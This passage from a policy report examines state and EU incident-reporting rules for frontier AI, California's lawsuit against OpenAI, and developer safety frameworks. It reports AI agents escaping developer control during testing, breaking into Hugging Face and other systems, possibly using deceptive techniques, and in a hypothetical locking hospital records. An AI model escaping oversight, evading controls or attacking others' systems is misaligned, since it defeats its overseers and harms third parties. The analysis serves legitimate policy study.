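| Monday 8 March | EU code: serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office |
| Thursday 18 March | California: loss of control causing death | Office of Emergency Services |

Neither state law requires the developer to warn the hospital, although the authority the developer contacts on Thursday would presumably do so. The developer must also do what it promised in its published framework for such a case, which may be very little.

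If the agent had locked the records without hurting anyone, the developer would probably not have to report the incident to either state. Under the state laws, loss of control counts only when it causes death or injury, and damage to one hospital is far below the $1 billion threshold. The EU's five-day reporting deadline would still apply.

The developer might not have to report the extortion in the opening example to the state, even if a patient died. The extortionist was directing the model himself, so the developer could argue that nobody had lost control of it. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, and a court might reject that argument. Under the EU code, the developer would have to report both the breach and the death.

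The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face also fell outside California's SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state said the intrusion did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Nobody was hurt, and the deception clause applies only if the agents got round the developer's controls and also used deceptive techniques in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe.

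### What developers have published

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It explains how the company assesses and reduces the risks of cyberattacks, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of models that sabotage work or escape control. It also covers how the company protects model parameters and responds to safety incidents.

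Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, which lets the company promise more than California law requires. But the state may be unable to penalise Anthropic for breaking a promise that appears only in that policy, unless the company also made a misleading statement about its risks.

Outside graders expect more of a framework than the law requires. A December 2025 evaluation by Stelling and colleagues gave the 12 companies overall scores between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored only 52%. Many of the companies scored 10% or less on emergency procedures or internal audit.

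These scores describe frameworks written before California's SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the law improved them. Half a year after the law took effect, the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index still found that some frameworks lacked clear decision authority. This is unsurprising, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to say who decides.

### California's suit against OpenAI

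On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute on its title page. Both laws are much older than SB 53, and neither requires a death or $1 billion in damage.

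The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also alleges that it broke its internal policies. Public nuisance law protects rights shared by a community or a large number of people. Bonta argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger any computer connected to the internet. The complaint mentions targets besides Hugging Face, including foreign government databases that hold health information.

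OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports. Bonta accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

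One passage in Bonta's complaint is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published timeline. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert after Hugging Face had announced the breach but a day before the two companies connected their investigations.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and return improperly obtained money. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents once each, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million customers who relied on a misleading statement.

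OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. Anthropic's incidents support the point that OpenAI isn't alone, but they aren't evidence against the allegation that OpenAI misdescribed its precautions.

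The suit is at its earliest stage, and the allegations are untested. The claim about misleading statements looks more conventional than the nuisance claim, because a court can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. The nuisance claim may be harder to win, since most of the known damage fell on a few companies. OpenAI's internal records could matter more than the penalties. If the case proceeds, the state can seek documents showing why staff let the June evaluation continue, a question that outside investigators had no remit to examine.

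### Whether the rules should be binding

Careful developers pay for monitoring, drills and audits that their rivals can skip, and a binding rule makes those rivals pay too. This is why DNA companies asked Congress to make screening mandatory. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the July incident. Experience in banking suggests that penalties matter too, since few banks reported suspicious cash until regulators began to fine them.

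Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* on the grounds that governments need evidence before they can write better rules, and that developers hold most of it. Under their approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the state checks their claims. Singer and colleagues concede that California still has to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of the paper's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the incident reports.

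The July intrusion exposed a gap in this approach. Regulators could have learned from the incident, but SB 53 didn't require anyone to report it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A simpler fix would be to lower the threshold and require a report whenever an agent breaks into another organisation's computers, whether or not anyone is hurt.

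Critics of binding rules worry that lawmakers will lock in the wrong practices, and Singer and colleagues accept that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies in a field that changes this fast. No AI developer has yet tested the full internal audit scheme that Gomez and colleagues propose, so a law that prescribed it in detail would be premature. But broad duties can be too vague. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, objected that the original RAISE Act would impose them "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature responded by bringing the act into line with California's.

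That change also weakens the complaint that companies face a confusing patchwork of state laws. California and New York now use almost the same definitions and require almost the same framework. Their reporting deadlines still differ, but a company that reports to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

The federal government has nevertheless tried to limit state AI laws. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general opposed a proposal to override these laws through the annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The White House then issued an order seeking to restrain the states through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, IAPP reports. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws it considers unduly burdensome.

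A single national rule would be simpler for developers, and a federal agency could have better access to intelligence about attackers. Both state laws already let state offices accept compliance with a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict, although developers would still have to send New York copies of the reports.

The danger is that Congress could override the state laws without replacing them. American developers would then no longer have to publish a framework or report critical safety incidents under state law, though those that sell in Europe would still have to follow the EU's rules. California's suit might survive because it rests on general laws against deception and nuisance, depending on how Congress worded the override.
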